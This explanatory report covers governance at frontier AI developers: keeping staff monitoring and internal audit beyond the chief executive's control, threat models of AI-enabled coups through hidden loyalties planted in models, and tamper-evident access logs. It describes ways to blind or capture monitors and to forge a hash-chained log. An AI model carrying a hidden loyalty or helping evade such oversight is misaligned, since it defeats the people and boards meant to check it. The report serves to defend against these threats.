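# Separating staff monitoring and internal audit from executive command at AI developers

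## Monitoring, audit and command inside an AI developer

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, monitors its own staff much as a bank does. Its computer systems record who opens which files, and a security team looks for employees who might steal or sabotage something. In some companies, auditors test whether these controls work. The security team and the auditors usually report, through their managers, to the chief executive. Executive command is the ordinary power to hire, dismiss, fund and give orders, and every company needs it. Separating monitoring and audit from executive command means that the chief executive and the managers below cannot decide alone what the monitors see, whom they investigate or what they report. How much power executives should have over monitors and auditors is an open question.

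### From a log entry to the board

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer opens a file of model weights on a Sunday evening. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer. The engineer has permission to read the file because her team is preparing the model for release. She usually works with a small part of it, but this time she copies the whole file to another machine.

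The storage system writes an entry in the access log with her account name, the file, the action, the machine and the time. An infrastructure engineer decided months earlier which actions the system should record and how long it should keep the entries. Monitoring software compares the entry with her usual pattern of work and sends an alert to an analyst in the company's insider-threat programme. The analyst looks for a work order that would explain the copy, checks the door records for that evening and finds nothing. She could close the alert as harmless, but she takes it to her manager.

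The head of security then opens an inquiry. The company's lawyers decide which of the engineer's messages the investigators may read, and someone from human resources sits in on the interview. The investigators learn that a colleague had asked the engineer in the corridor to try the model on new hardware. The head of security closes the case with a warning and orders the infrastructure team to narrow her permissions.

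Some months later an internal auditor samples thirty of the year's alerts, including hers. He reviews how the alert was handled, not her conduct. He checks whether the log was complete, whether the analyst responded within the time company policy allows, whether the evidence supports closing the case, and whether anyone actually narrowed the permissions. In six of the thirty cases nobody wrote down a reason for closing the alert. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports this to the audit committee, the directors who handle audit for the board. The committee asks the head of security to set a deadline for fixing the problem, and the auditor tests again after that date.

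Companies divide monitoring, audit and command in different ways, and a small company may give several of these roles to one person. The three functions still have different inputs and outputs.

| Function | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Events on the company's systems: an account opens, copies, changes or uses a file or a model | A dated record of who did what |
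| Insider-threat programme | Log entries, alerts, door and personnel records, tips from colleagues | A decision about a person: close the case, investigate, restrict access or refer to others |
| Internal audit | Policies, samples of past cases, interviews, its own tests | A finding about a control, with the evidence, for the board |

An access log contains no judgement about anyone, but people chose which systems it covers and which actions it records. It shows which account acted, but not always which person. An insider-threat programme deals with harm by people who have legitimate access, such as employees and contractors, so it cannot rely on keeping them out. Those running the programme have to tell a theft from an unusual working day, so they need to know a good deal about the staff.

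"Internal audit" can loosely mean any check that a company carries out on itself, including a safety team's tests of a new model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) uses a stricter sense, which is the one that matters for oversight of staff. It defines internal audit as a standing function that evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance, is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board. Such a function provides assurance, meaning an evidence-backed statement of whether a control or process works. Working from public information, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have one. Six companies have since signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls for an internal team to check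 that controls are working, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Those controls concern the behaviour of models, so the same teams will not necessarily test controls on staff.

### Three lines and two kinds of reporting

These roles are usually described using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a version reissued on 8 July 2026 and aimed mainly at boards. Mims (2026) summarises the three lines in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The first line is the people who run operations and own the associated risks. The second line is risk specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and takes no management decisions.

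In the Sunday case, the engineer and the infrastructure team belong to operations. The insider-threat programme fits best among the risk specialists, although a security team that also runs the storage system's defences belongs partly to both groups. On Mims's account, the specialists monitor and challenge "in support of management". The IIA's *Governing the Internal Audit Function* describes only one role inside the company, internal audit, as independent of management. Under this model, one would therefore expect an insider-threat programme to be under the chief executive's command.

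Boards need the third line because most non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, which, as Schuett points out, may be what the executives think the board wants to hear. In the remedy he describes, the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive reports on how far to trust that account. In the Sunday case, the head of security could have sincerely reported that her team had dealt with every alert. The board learned of the six undocumented closures only because someone outside her team had looked.

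An auditor usually has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to whoever approves the auditor's mandate, plan and budget and decides on appointment and dismissal. The administrative line runs to whoever handles day-to-day matters such as expenses and office support. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) place the functional line with the board and treat an administrative line to the chief executive as good practice because it gives the auditor access to senior managers and the standing to challenge them. This can be awkward, since the auditor may have to question the conduct of the same executive whose rank lends them that standing. The arrangement works only if the board keeps the powers that could end an audit, above all dismissal and control of the budget.

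Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it, or complete and conceal it, alone. In an accounts department, one clerk enters an invoice and another releases the payment. At an AI developer, the engineer who can read the weights should not also be able to edit the log of who read them, and the person who asks for access should not be the one who grants it. A thief then needs an accomplice, who might refuse to help or tell someone else.

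### When the subject commands the monitors

The case could end differently if the account that copied the weights belonged to the chief executive, or to an engineer acting on his instructions. The storage system would write the same entry, and the software might well raise the same alert. But the analyst who should ask the questions reports, through a manager and the head of security, to the chief executive. The lawyers who decide what investigators may read also work for him. The case could end there without anyone deleting anything, because the analyst might assume that the chief executive has his reasons, and the head of security might accept a one-line explanation from him that she would never accept from an engineer.

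All the controls that worked on the engineer are still in place, but they might not work on the chief executive. They relied, without a written rule, on the engineer being unable to dismiss the analyst, cut her budget or tell her to drop the matter.

Separation of duties has the same weakness. Dividing a task between two people protects the company if each can refuse independently of the other. If both depend on one superior for their jobs, that superior may be able to make both comply with a single instruction, so two signatures on an approval form may amount to one check.

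Capture is the state in which a monitoring or audit function serves the person it should be able to check. It takes two forms.

- **Blinding.** The monitors do not see, or do not report, what the executive does. The log may leave out certain accounts, the alert rules may exempt senior staff, the inquiry may never open, or a paragraph may drop out of the report before the board reads it. On the audit side, the examples of interference that the IIA lists include restricting auditors' access to records and pressing them to suppress or change findings.
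- **Misuse.** The executive directs the monitors against staff. He might ask the analyst to find out who has been speaking to a journalist, or who opened a draft safety assessment shortly before a director began asking about it. The logs that exposed the Sunday copy can answer both questions.

Misuse is the harder of the two to recognise from the record. Companies have good reasons to look for leaks, and a search meant to protect the company's secrets can use the same queries as one meant to protect its chief executive from criticism. The searches differ in who asked for them and why, which an ordinary access log does not record.

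Blinding and misuse also call for opposite remedies, so more monitoring is a poor answer to either. A programme that covers more of the company is harder to hide from, but it is also more useful to anyone who controls it. Strengthening the monitors without changing who directs them could reduce the danger from ordinary employees while increasing the danger from the company's leaders.

Senior managers probably influence internal audit less often through outright orders than through subtler means. Schuett writes that internal audit should in theory be independent of senior management, but that in practice senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and that every audit function struggles continually to stay independent. An auditor who hopes to be promoted into management may soften a finding without being asked.

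The chief executive's power still has limits. Someone who receives an improper order can refuse, resign or tell a director, and the board can dismiss the chief executive if it finds out in time. There are also good reasons to leave much of the monitoring under executive command. If someone is copying model weights out of the building, a person with authority has to cut off access within minutes, which a committee of part-time directors cannot do. A security team that answered to nobody would also be a danger to staff. Separation should therefore cover a limited set of decisions, such as who may switch off a log, who may open or close an inquiry into a senior person and who may dismiss the auditor, while executives can continue to run the team day to day.

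### What a frontier developer has to lose

Most large companies face some version of this problem. Frontier developers guard unusual assets, so a monitoring failure there would have different consequences.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insiders (employees or contractors with privileged access) as one of the two main sources of threat from the models that developers use internally, and notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI recognise both sources. It lists the unauthorised copying of model weights among the principal harms. Copying leaves the original in place, so a log entry may be the only trace. The company also has no reliable way of getting a copy back.

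*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that develops it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, and think that some may never be released. Whoever controls the access list for such a system decides who may use abilities that nobody outside the company has. Stix and colleagues worry, among other things, that this access could allow an undetected build-up of power.

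The internal version of a model may also differ from the public one in its safeguards and permissions. Some developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Researchers have legitimate uses for these versions, such as testing what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. But an employee can misuse one just by asking it questions, and that misuse would not appear in a log that records only the copying of files. Oversight of staff therefore has to cover the use of models as well as the movement of files. Records of model use are also sensitive, because they show what each researcher has been working on and asking about.

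Outsiders cannot easily make up for a failure of these internal checks, because they can test a public model but may not know that an internal one exists. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies could use their internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but found no public evidence for or against this.

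## How one executive could gain control of the monitors

A chief executive might be able to take control of the people who monitor him without breaking any rules. Companies give their chief executives authority over every department, and at least six of the powers this includes affect monitoring and audit. All six have everyday uses, but each can also be used both to blind the monitors and to misuse them.

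### Six ordinary powers

| Power | How it can blind the monitors | How it can turn them on staff | What it leaves on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the head of a function | A loyal head leaves senior people alone | A loyal head agrees to searches that a predecessor refused | A dated personnel decision, usually with a harmless reason |
| Setting pay and budget | The team is too small to look at senior accounts | Money moves from detecting theft to finding critics | Budgets and bonus terms |
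| Defining scope | Executive offices or certain models fall outside the plan | The plan grows to cover contact with journalists or regulators | Successive versions of the policy or audit plan |
| Granting exemptions | Alerts ignore certain accounts | Investigators may skip the usual legal review | An entry in a register, if the company keeps one |
| Choosing which inquiries open | No inquiry opens into an ally | An inquiry opens into a critic | A file on the critic, often nothing on the ally |
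| Filtering what the board hears | Findings arrive softened or not at all | Directors hear about a leak but not the complaint behind it | Differences between the drafts and the final report |

An executive can gain control slowly through appointments. If he picks a head of security for her loyalty, he may never have to ask her for anything, because she will decide for herself not to look into his affairs. Dismissing a head of security also influences the deputies who stay, who will draw their own conclusions about why she left. To detect this, an outsider would have to notice that the change came a few weeks after an inquiry reached someone senior, and one such coincidence is weak evidence. A head of security also lacks the protection against dismissal that the IIA's standards give the chief audit executive.

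Changes to pay and budget are easier to explain away. If a chief executive cuts every department by a tenth, the audit team may lose an auditor without anyone suspecting a motive. Bonuses can weaken monitoring as much as cuts can, because a head of security whose bonus depends on releasing a model on time has a personal reason to close an inquiry that would delay it. The company's accounts show how much it spent on monitoring, but not what a larger team would have found.

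An audit's limited scope can mislead a board even when everyone on the monitoring team is honest. If the audit plan covers the research teams but leaves out the executive offices, directors may take an accurate report as reassurance about the whole company. A director could spot the gap by comparing the plan with a list of the company's teams, systems and models, but only if the list is complete. The chief executive may be one of the few people who know about a model in internal use, so the list may omit it.

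Almost every company exempts someone from some monitoring, for example because lawyers' files contain privileged advice or because a chief executive's messages may concern a merger that most of the security team should not know about. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, rates insider threats in general as moderately likely and argues that executives face weaker constraints than typical insiders. It notes that senior leaders can often override security controls and can justify unusual access, and it cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. An exemption is well documented if it has a named owner, a reason and an end date, but an informal understanding between two senior people may leave no record.

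An inquiry leaves a fuller record than a decision not to open one. If the head of security investigates a critic of the chief executive, she creates a file that an auditor or a court can read later, but if she decides not to investigate one of his allies, she may leave only a closed alert. An auditor could look for a pattern by counting the alerts about senior accounts and how many of them led to an inquiry. But a company has few senior people, so the numbers would be small.

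A chief executive who controls what the board hears can undo honest monitoring and auditing. Drafts of the reports to the board would reveal his interference, but directors may never ask for them. Having outsiders read the reports would help, although good security limits how many people can see them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The paper proposes that developers send regulators detailed evidence about their insider defences in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit a public version. The chief executive cannot dismiss a regulator, but his staff would still prepare the evidence.

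### Three checks under one superior

Companies rely on several checks because any one of them can fail. Suppose that an analyst, an investigator and an internal auditor each miss a certain kind of abuse 20% of the time, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now add a 10% chance that the one executive who appoints all three disables them together. If he does, all three fail for certain. If he does not, which happens 90% of the time, they fail together only by accident:

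0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.1072

The chance of complete failure is now about 10.7%, more than thirteen times as high as before. All the inputs are invented, and the 10% is not an estimate of how often executives do this. The example shows how a shared superior changes the value of having several checks. With the same invented inputs, some remedies help far more than others:

| Change to the arrangement | Chance that every check fails |
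|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| Halve each check's own failure rate, to 10% | 10.1% |
| Add a fourth check under the same executive | 10.1% |
| Move one of the three checks beyond the executive's reach | 2.7% |

Improving the checks or adding more barely reduces the risk, because almost all of it now comes from the executive. Moving one check out of his control removes about three quarters of the risk, assuming that check still catches 80% of abuses after he has disabled the others. An auditor who depends on the security team for logs and case files would catch fewer.

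The conclusion holds even if the chance that the executive disables all three checks is 1% rather than 10%, because that would still raise the original 0.8% to about 1.8%.

### From captured monitors to seized power

Everything so far could happen in a company with no advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make the consequences much more serious, because a small group, or even one person, could use it to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. The people they worry about most include leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

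The report's argument starts from the fact that rulers have always depended on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy, and enough of the workforce to turn up. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. AI in April 2025 was still well short of this. Systems that capable could replace the people a leader now depends on, and the systems' loyalties would be determined by how they were designed.

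In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains AI systems to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the systems to have ethical constraints as well as legal ones, but management successfully argues that ethical constraints would harm productivity. The finished systems will therefore follow orders that are unethical but legal, which could include an order to give the next generation of AI a hidden loyalty.

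An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users while working for someone else. In 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because of the technical work involved. A chief executive whose AI systems did that work would not need human colleagues to help. Each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, until governments and armies relied on systems loyal to him. Outside auditors might miss the hidden loyalty because their own AI was weaker or because the company gave them too little access.

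Exclusive access is the part of the argument closest to staff monitoring. As models become more dangerous, developers will probably limit which employees can use the strongest ones. Forethought doubts that these limits would hold for chief executives, who could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on the grounds that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. Unlike other exemptions, this one would cover abilities that nobody else had, and an executive could use them to create hidden loyalties that others were not equipped to find.

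Some of the report's recommendations to developers would be useful even in a company whose chief executive controlled the security team. These include writing rules against assisting coups into the documents that govern how models behave, training models to refuse requests to plant hidden loyalties or bypass security, and sharing more information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. Someone outside the chief executive's command would still have to confirm that the company had followed them.

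Other recommendations depend directly on independent monitors:

- **Reviewing internal use of AI.** Developers should log how staff use models and compare it with each person's role and duties. Reviewers who work for the chief executive would find it hard to question his own use.
- **Auditing models for hidden loyalties.** The auditors should ideally come from outside and see the model's internals, its training data and the history of the code. If a company refuses outsiders full access, Forethought would accept an internal team with more access alongside external auditors with less. Much would then depend on the internal team's independence.
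- **Securing systems against senior executives.** The report treats insiders, especially senior executives, as the most significant threat to the integrity of a model. A security team cannot guard against an executive who can order it to stand down.
- **Dividing the work and requiring joint consent.** Different teams would write the rules for a model, prepare the training data and run the training. Sensitive research could need multi-party approval, meaning the consent of a set number of named people. The report acknowledges that two people could still conspire to write and approve harmful code.
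- **Giving others the executive's access.** The board, many employees, auditors and regulators should be able to use the same capabilities as the company's leaders, or at least monitor how the leaders use them.

In their work on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues similarly propose a board and a separate team to supervise the use of unreleased systems, with each person's level of access based on need. A chief executive who chose the members of these new bodies and set their budgets would have the same six powers over them as over the existing ones.

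### When software replaces the analyst

The analyst in the Sunday case could have refused an order to ignore an alert about the chief executive, or reported the order. Most people would probably do neither, but an executive could not be sure who would. Forethought describes people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. It mainly means soldiers and officials, but the same reluctance protects a company's staff on a smaller scale.

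Developers have good reason to automate analysts' work, because AI systems can read every alert, collect the relevant records and draft a recommendation faster than a person can. But suppose a company replaces thirty analysts with one AI system and two engineers who maintain its instructions. If the system stopped checking a certain group of accounts, the thirty analysts who might have noticed would be gone. To arrange this, an executive would need the cooperation of only the two engineers, or perhaps only of the manager who could replace them.

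Automation also removes a practical limit on misuse. Human analysts can read only a small part of what employees write. An executive who wanted to search all staff messages for criticism would have to take many analysts away from other work, and some might object or tell others about it. An AI system could do the search quickly, without a human reader who might recognise a colleague's name. OpenAI has reportedly used an AI tool to look for leaks.

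An automated monitor could also be harder to intimidate than a human one because it has no career to protect. It could apply the same test to the chief executive's account as to an engineer's. Forethought suggests that AI systems in private organisations should not help executives undermine oversight by boards or shareholders. A monitoring system that followed this rule would refuse an instruction to ignore the chief executive's activity and could send a record of the request to the board.

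Such a rule is only as secure as the control over the system's training and settings. If the engineers who can change them report to the chief executive, he has another way to control the monitors. A model also cannot always distinguish proper requests from improper ones, because safety researchers sometimes have good reasons to build a model with a hidden loyalty, for example to test whether auditors can detect it. Forethought tentatively suggests allowing ambiguous work, logging it and later comparing it with the person's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it. Either approach would still require some humans, and their independence would matter more because there would be fewer of them.

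### How well the argument holds

An executive who controlled the security team would still need to take several more steps to carry out a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan challenged several of those steps. He doubted that a company could keep such a plan secret, since news would get out if managers told their employees about it. Davidson agreed that telling them would backfire, but he is concerned about a later period, when AI systems do most of the research and managers have few employees to tell.

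The number of people needed is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a company whose research still depends on its staff could carry out a coup. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an executive could capture the monitors, because keeping one inquiry closed may require help from only the head of security and a lawyer, neither of whom has to know about any larger plan.

Davidson himself raised other difficulties for an executive trying to seize power. Someone might test a stored copy of a model five years later, with better methods, and discover the hidden loyalty. Training records might survive, and employees might run their own tests. Armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, not copies of one company's model, and military contractors would check the designs. He did not know whether a hidden loyalty could survive all this, and thought the uncertainty might deter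 an executive. One of his proposals is that developers store copies of their models in a secure place outside the company, so that an executive could not destroy the evidence.

Filan also argued that an executive who had built a secretly loyal system should worry that it was secretly disloyal to him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have private tests that the system had not learned to pass. But he accepted that executives who worried about this would be slower to push their AI into the armed forces, which would make a coup harder.

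Staff who can leave are another check, and Filan pointed out that people in the industry move between companies. They take general knowledge with them, so a radical change at one developer is hard to hide, and no developer gets very far ahead. Davidson thinks much of the protection comes from having at least two separate developers. Their AI systems could audit each other for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's system shut down a robot controlled by the other's. A developer might also use a competitor's model to review its own access logs, though it would have to expose some of its most sensitive records.

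Forethought agrees that a single dominant developer would be more dangerous than several, but still sees a serious risk when several companies have similar capabilities. It also expects the number of companies to fall as costs rise, and thinks automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Competition is also limited as a check on capture because a rival cannot see which inquiries another company's head of security has closed. Departing employees may know, but they lose access to the records. Staff threats to leave can even strengthen a chief executive, as in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

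The most awkward objection is that a powerful leader could remove the proposed safeguards before attempting anything. The report concedes that this is a real risk, but replies that no company leader can unilaterally cancel government oversight, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share in decisions. Safeguards that barely reduce productivity are also harder to abolish with a plausible excuse. Perhaps most importantly, some leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent many attempts. This last reply applies well to the capture of monitors, because a chief executive who has to dismiss an auditor before he can hide something must take a visible step that a director may question.

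Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He multiplied two uncertain steps, each roughly 40% likely, to get 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a head of state or a company might attempt it. The estimate is too rough to settle how much a developer should spend on independent monitoring. The case for separation does not depend on it, because an executive with no ambition to rule a country can still hide his own misconduct or pursue a critic.

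Legal liability probably restrains that kind of executive more than it would restrain someone who expected to end up above the law. It should also restrain company leaders more than heads of state. As Davidson notes, a president can take each step openly and claim it is legitimate, whereas a company's leaders would have to act in secret. But prosecutors and claimants need evidence, and much of it would be in access logs, messages and case files kept by the chief executive's subordinates.

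## Access logs that no one person can alter or switch off

A director or prosecutor who suspects a chief executive needs a record that the executive could not have edited. Cryptographers found a way to detect later changes to a log decades ago, and it costs little to run. A developer still has to decide which events to record, who can change the settings, and who outside the chief executive's command can check the result.

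### What the log has to cover

A chief executive who wants a copy of the model weights can usually have an engineer or an AI agent make it, or grant a friend temporary access. A log of who opened the weights file would show the engineer, the agent or the friend, but not the executive. To show the executive's role, the log has to cover at least five kinds of event.

Access to the model weights is the most obvious thing to log. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security for AI developers. Even the lowest includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At the second level, the log also covers running code that can access the weights and editing any code or settings that affect security. RAND notes that researchers at this level may have made untracked copies on other servers. A log on the main store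 would not record who opens those copies.

The log must also cover the use of internal models with reduced safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post from 2026, lists several types besides the helpful-only versions. Researchers train some models to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour, and fine-tune others to find out how dangerous a model could become. A developer may never evaluate such a model if it does not plan to release it. The post therefore recommends a full inventory of internal models. The inventory is also necessary for logging, because engineers cannot set up logs for models they do not know about.

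AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, can make it harder to tell from a log who ordered an action. If an executive tells an agent to find a file and move it, the storage system may log only the agent's user account. The entry should also name the person who gave the instruction, even when one agent passes the work to another. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already includes a control that fits this case, which requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took a given action.

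The log should record changes to permissions, because access can be brief. An administrator might add an account to the access list on Friday evening and remove it on Sunday, and on Monday the list would look unchanged. The log should show who asked for the access, who approved it and when it ended.

The log also has to record changes to the logging itself, such as pausing it, exempting an account or shortening how long the company keeps entries. NIST tells organisations to log every use of privileged functions, which include disabling or altering a security control. Entries about logging changes should go to a separate system, since an administrator who switched off a log could otherwise delete the record of doing so.

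### A chain of fingerprints

Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.

A log becomes a hash chain when each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

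h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording the work of AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to prove the dates of documents.

In a simplified version of H, each entry has a number. The function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The starting fingerprint, h(0), is 1. In this example, someone later rewrites the second entry so that the chief executive's account appears to have read a memo.

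| Entry | Its number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An engineer opens a test report | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 2. The chief executive's account copies the weights (later: reads a memo) | 45 (later: 20) | 77 | 52 |
| 3. An engineer starts a training run | 30 | 64 | 91 |

If the forger changes only the text, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 52 where the log still has 77, and knows that something is wrong from the second entry onwards. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype of such a check. A small program recalculates the chain using SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 32-byte fingerprints, and reports the first mismatch.

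A more careful forger would also replace 77 with 52 and 64 with 91. The log would then pass the check, and only someone who had written down the original 64 could tell that it had changed. (With the toy function, an entry numbered 146 would also give the same fingerprint as one numbered 45, a weakness that SHA-256 does not share.) Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third.

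A hash chain also cannot ensure that future entries are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explains that the chain protects the entries made before an attacker takes control of the system. After that, the attacker can add false entries, and the chain will link them the same way it links true ones.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check an entry in a simple chain, the checker must go through every later entry up to a fingerprint they trust. In a large company this is slow and shows the checker much of other people's work.

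A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The logging system computes a fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. A change to any entry changes the root.

Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor wants proof that it contains the third. She computes the fingerprint of entry 3 herself. The company gives her the fingerprint of entry 4, the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, and the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8. From these four fingerprints she can compute the root and compare it with the one she already holds.

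Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. Since doubling 20 times from a single entry gives about a million, the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach demonstrated a tamper-evident log of 80 million events that needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees for billions of records.

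The auditor in the example sees one entry and three fingerprints, but no other entries. She could still guess what a short entry says and test her guess against its fingerprint. To prevent this, the company can add a secret random number to each entry before taking the fingerprint.

A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. It can expose a company that shows the board one version of its log and an auditor another, if the board and the auditor compare their roots.

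### Keeping a copy beyond the executive's reach

All these checks need a trusted fingerprint of the log from before the forgery. If the company keeps the only copy of the fingerprint, someone with enough authority can have both it and the log replaced. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud service, which gives customers fingerprints of their activity logs. The customers have to trust Amazon, so the fingerprints would settle little in a dispute with Amazon. Fingerprints kept only by the company would likewise settle little when its chief executive is under suspicion.

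The company therefore has to send someone outside the executive's command at least a signed summary containing the log's root hash, the number of entries and the time. The number of entries shows whether anyone later removes entries from the end of the log. The signature stops the company from denying that it issued the summary. If the company sends a summary every hour, a forger has at most an hour to alter an entry before the change can be detected against the outside record. The company could send entries about executive accounts or logging changes immediately.

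A summary shows that someone has altered the log, but the outsider needs a copy of the entries to recover what was removed.

| What the outsider holds | What it makes possible | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed summaries | Detecting later changes and deletions | The volume and timing of activity |
| An encrypted copy, with the keys held by others | Restoring deleted entries when the key holders agree | The entries, if the keys leak too |
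| A readable copy | Investigating without the company's help | Everything in the log |

Signed summaries reveal so little that there is little security reason not to send them. An encrypted copy seems worth the risk for entries about weights, permissions and the logging itself, which would matter most in a case against an executive. A readable copy of everything would give spies a second place to learn what every researcher is doing.

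The choice of custodian matters more than the choice of software. A chief executive can still influence an outside law firm if it takes its instructions from him. A better arrangement would be a contract that only the board's audit committee can end, under which the custodian tells the committee directly if a summary is late or does not match earlier ones. Someone could still unplug the logging server, but the custodian would notice that the next summary was missing and tell the committee.

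### Three approvals out of five

Outside custody reveals tampering after it has happened. Multi-party approval makes it harder to switch the log off in the first place.

Suppose five custodians each hold a digital key, and the logging system accepts a change to its settings only if three of them sign it. An executive who wants an exemption for his account has to persuade three people. Three refusals block the change, because only two custodians are left to sign. In general, if a change needs k approvals out of n, n − k + 1 refusals stop it.

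Other thresholds have different weaknesses. If all five custodians had to agree, any one of them could block tampering with the log, but a single lost key would freeze its settings. If two were enough, the company could act faster, but an executive would need only two friendly custodians to change the settings. With three out of five, the system still works when two people are ill or on holiday.

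The calculation assumes that the five people decide independently. If the chief executive appointed all five and can dismiss them, they may in effect act as one person. Even three loyal custodians would be enough to approve any exemption he wanted and block any change he disliked, such as extending the log to the executive offices.

The chief executive should therefore control no more than two of the five custodians. He might choose two, the audit committee two and the outside custodian one. Any three signatures would then include at least one from someone he did not appoint. He could still try to win that person over, but that person could refuse without losing a job and might report the request.

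The rule also has to apply to the engineers who maintain the system. RAND recommended that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, and warned that someone could bypass this requirement with a "force" option or direct access to the files. An administrator who can edit the list of custodians alone can also get around the rule.

Emergencies are a fair objection to requiring several approvals. NIST says that organisations do not require two-person approval when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. Switching off a log is rarely urgent, though cutting off a suspected thief's access may well be. Because a fault in the logging software could bring down the storage system, one engineer might be allowed to pause a log for an hour, with all five custodians notified automatically.

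### What NIST and RAND ask for

NIST's catalogue covers much of the technical side. Its basic control on audit records requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert named people when it detects any of these. The catalogue adds stronger options:

- writing the log to media that nobody can overwrite
- storing it on a physically separate system, or on one with a different operating system
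- protecting it with cryptography, such as signed fingerprints
- letting only some privileged users manage the logging, or giving them read-only access
- requiring two people to approve the movement or deletion of records.

NIST's standard packages of controls leave out many of these options. Open Security Architecture, a website that presents the catalogue, lists separate storage and cryptographic protection in the package for high-impact systems, but does not list two-person approval in any package. An organisation could therefore meet NIST's strictest standard package and still let one administrator delete a log.

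NIST advises separating duties so that the security staff who administer access do not also administer the audit functions. It explains that privileged users who are themselves under audit may obstruct the audit or modify its records. The catalogue lets each organisation decide which people or roles hold these powers, and its text on these controls does not address who appoints them. A company could therefore comply by giving access control to one team and logs to another, even if both teams report to the same head of security.

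NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 on adapting the catalogue to AI systems, and later asked for comments by February 2026 on an outline for one type of system. In July 2026 it released a draft analysis of security in AI data centres. The draft lists insider threats among the dangers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

RAND's 2024 report addressed AI developers directly and drew on interviews with about thirty experts. Its recommendations on logs become stricter with each level:

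| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Measures on logs and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of which account reached the weights, and when |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A record of all sensitive actions, in a system that accepts new entries but no edits |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Regular human review of samples; several approvers, including a senior executive, for each full copy of the weights |
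| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Logs that hardware protects from editing; at least 24 hours for colleagues to review changes to the code that controls access to the weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works with the system alone |

A hardware device called a data diode can protect a log by letting data travel in only one direction. Log entries pass through it to a separate network, and no command can come back to change them. Someone with physical access to that network could still interfere, so it matters who holds the keys to the room that houses it.

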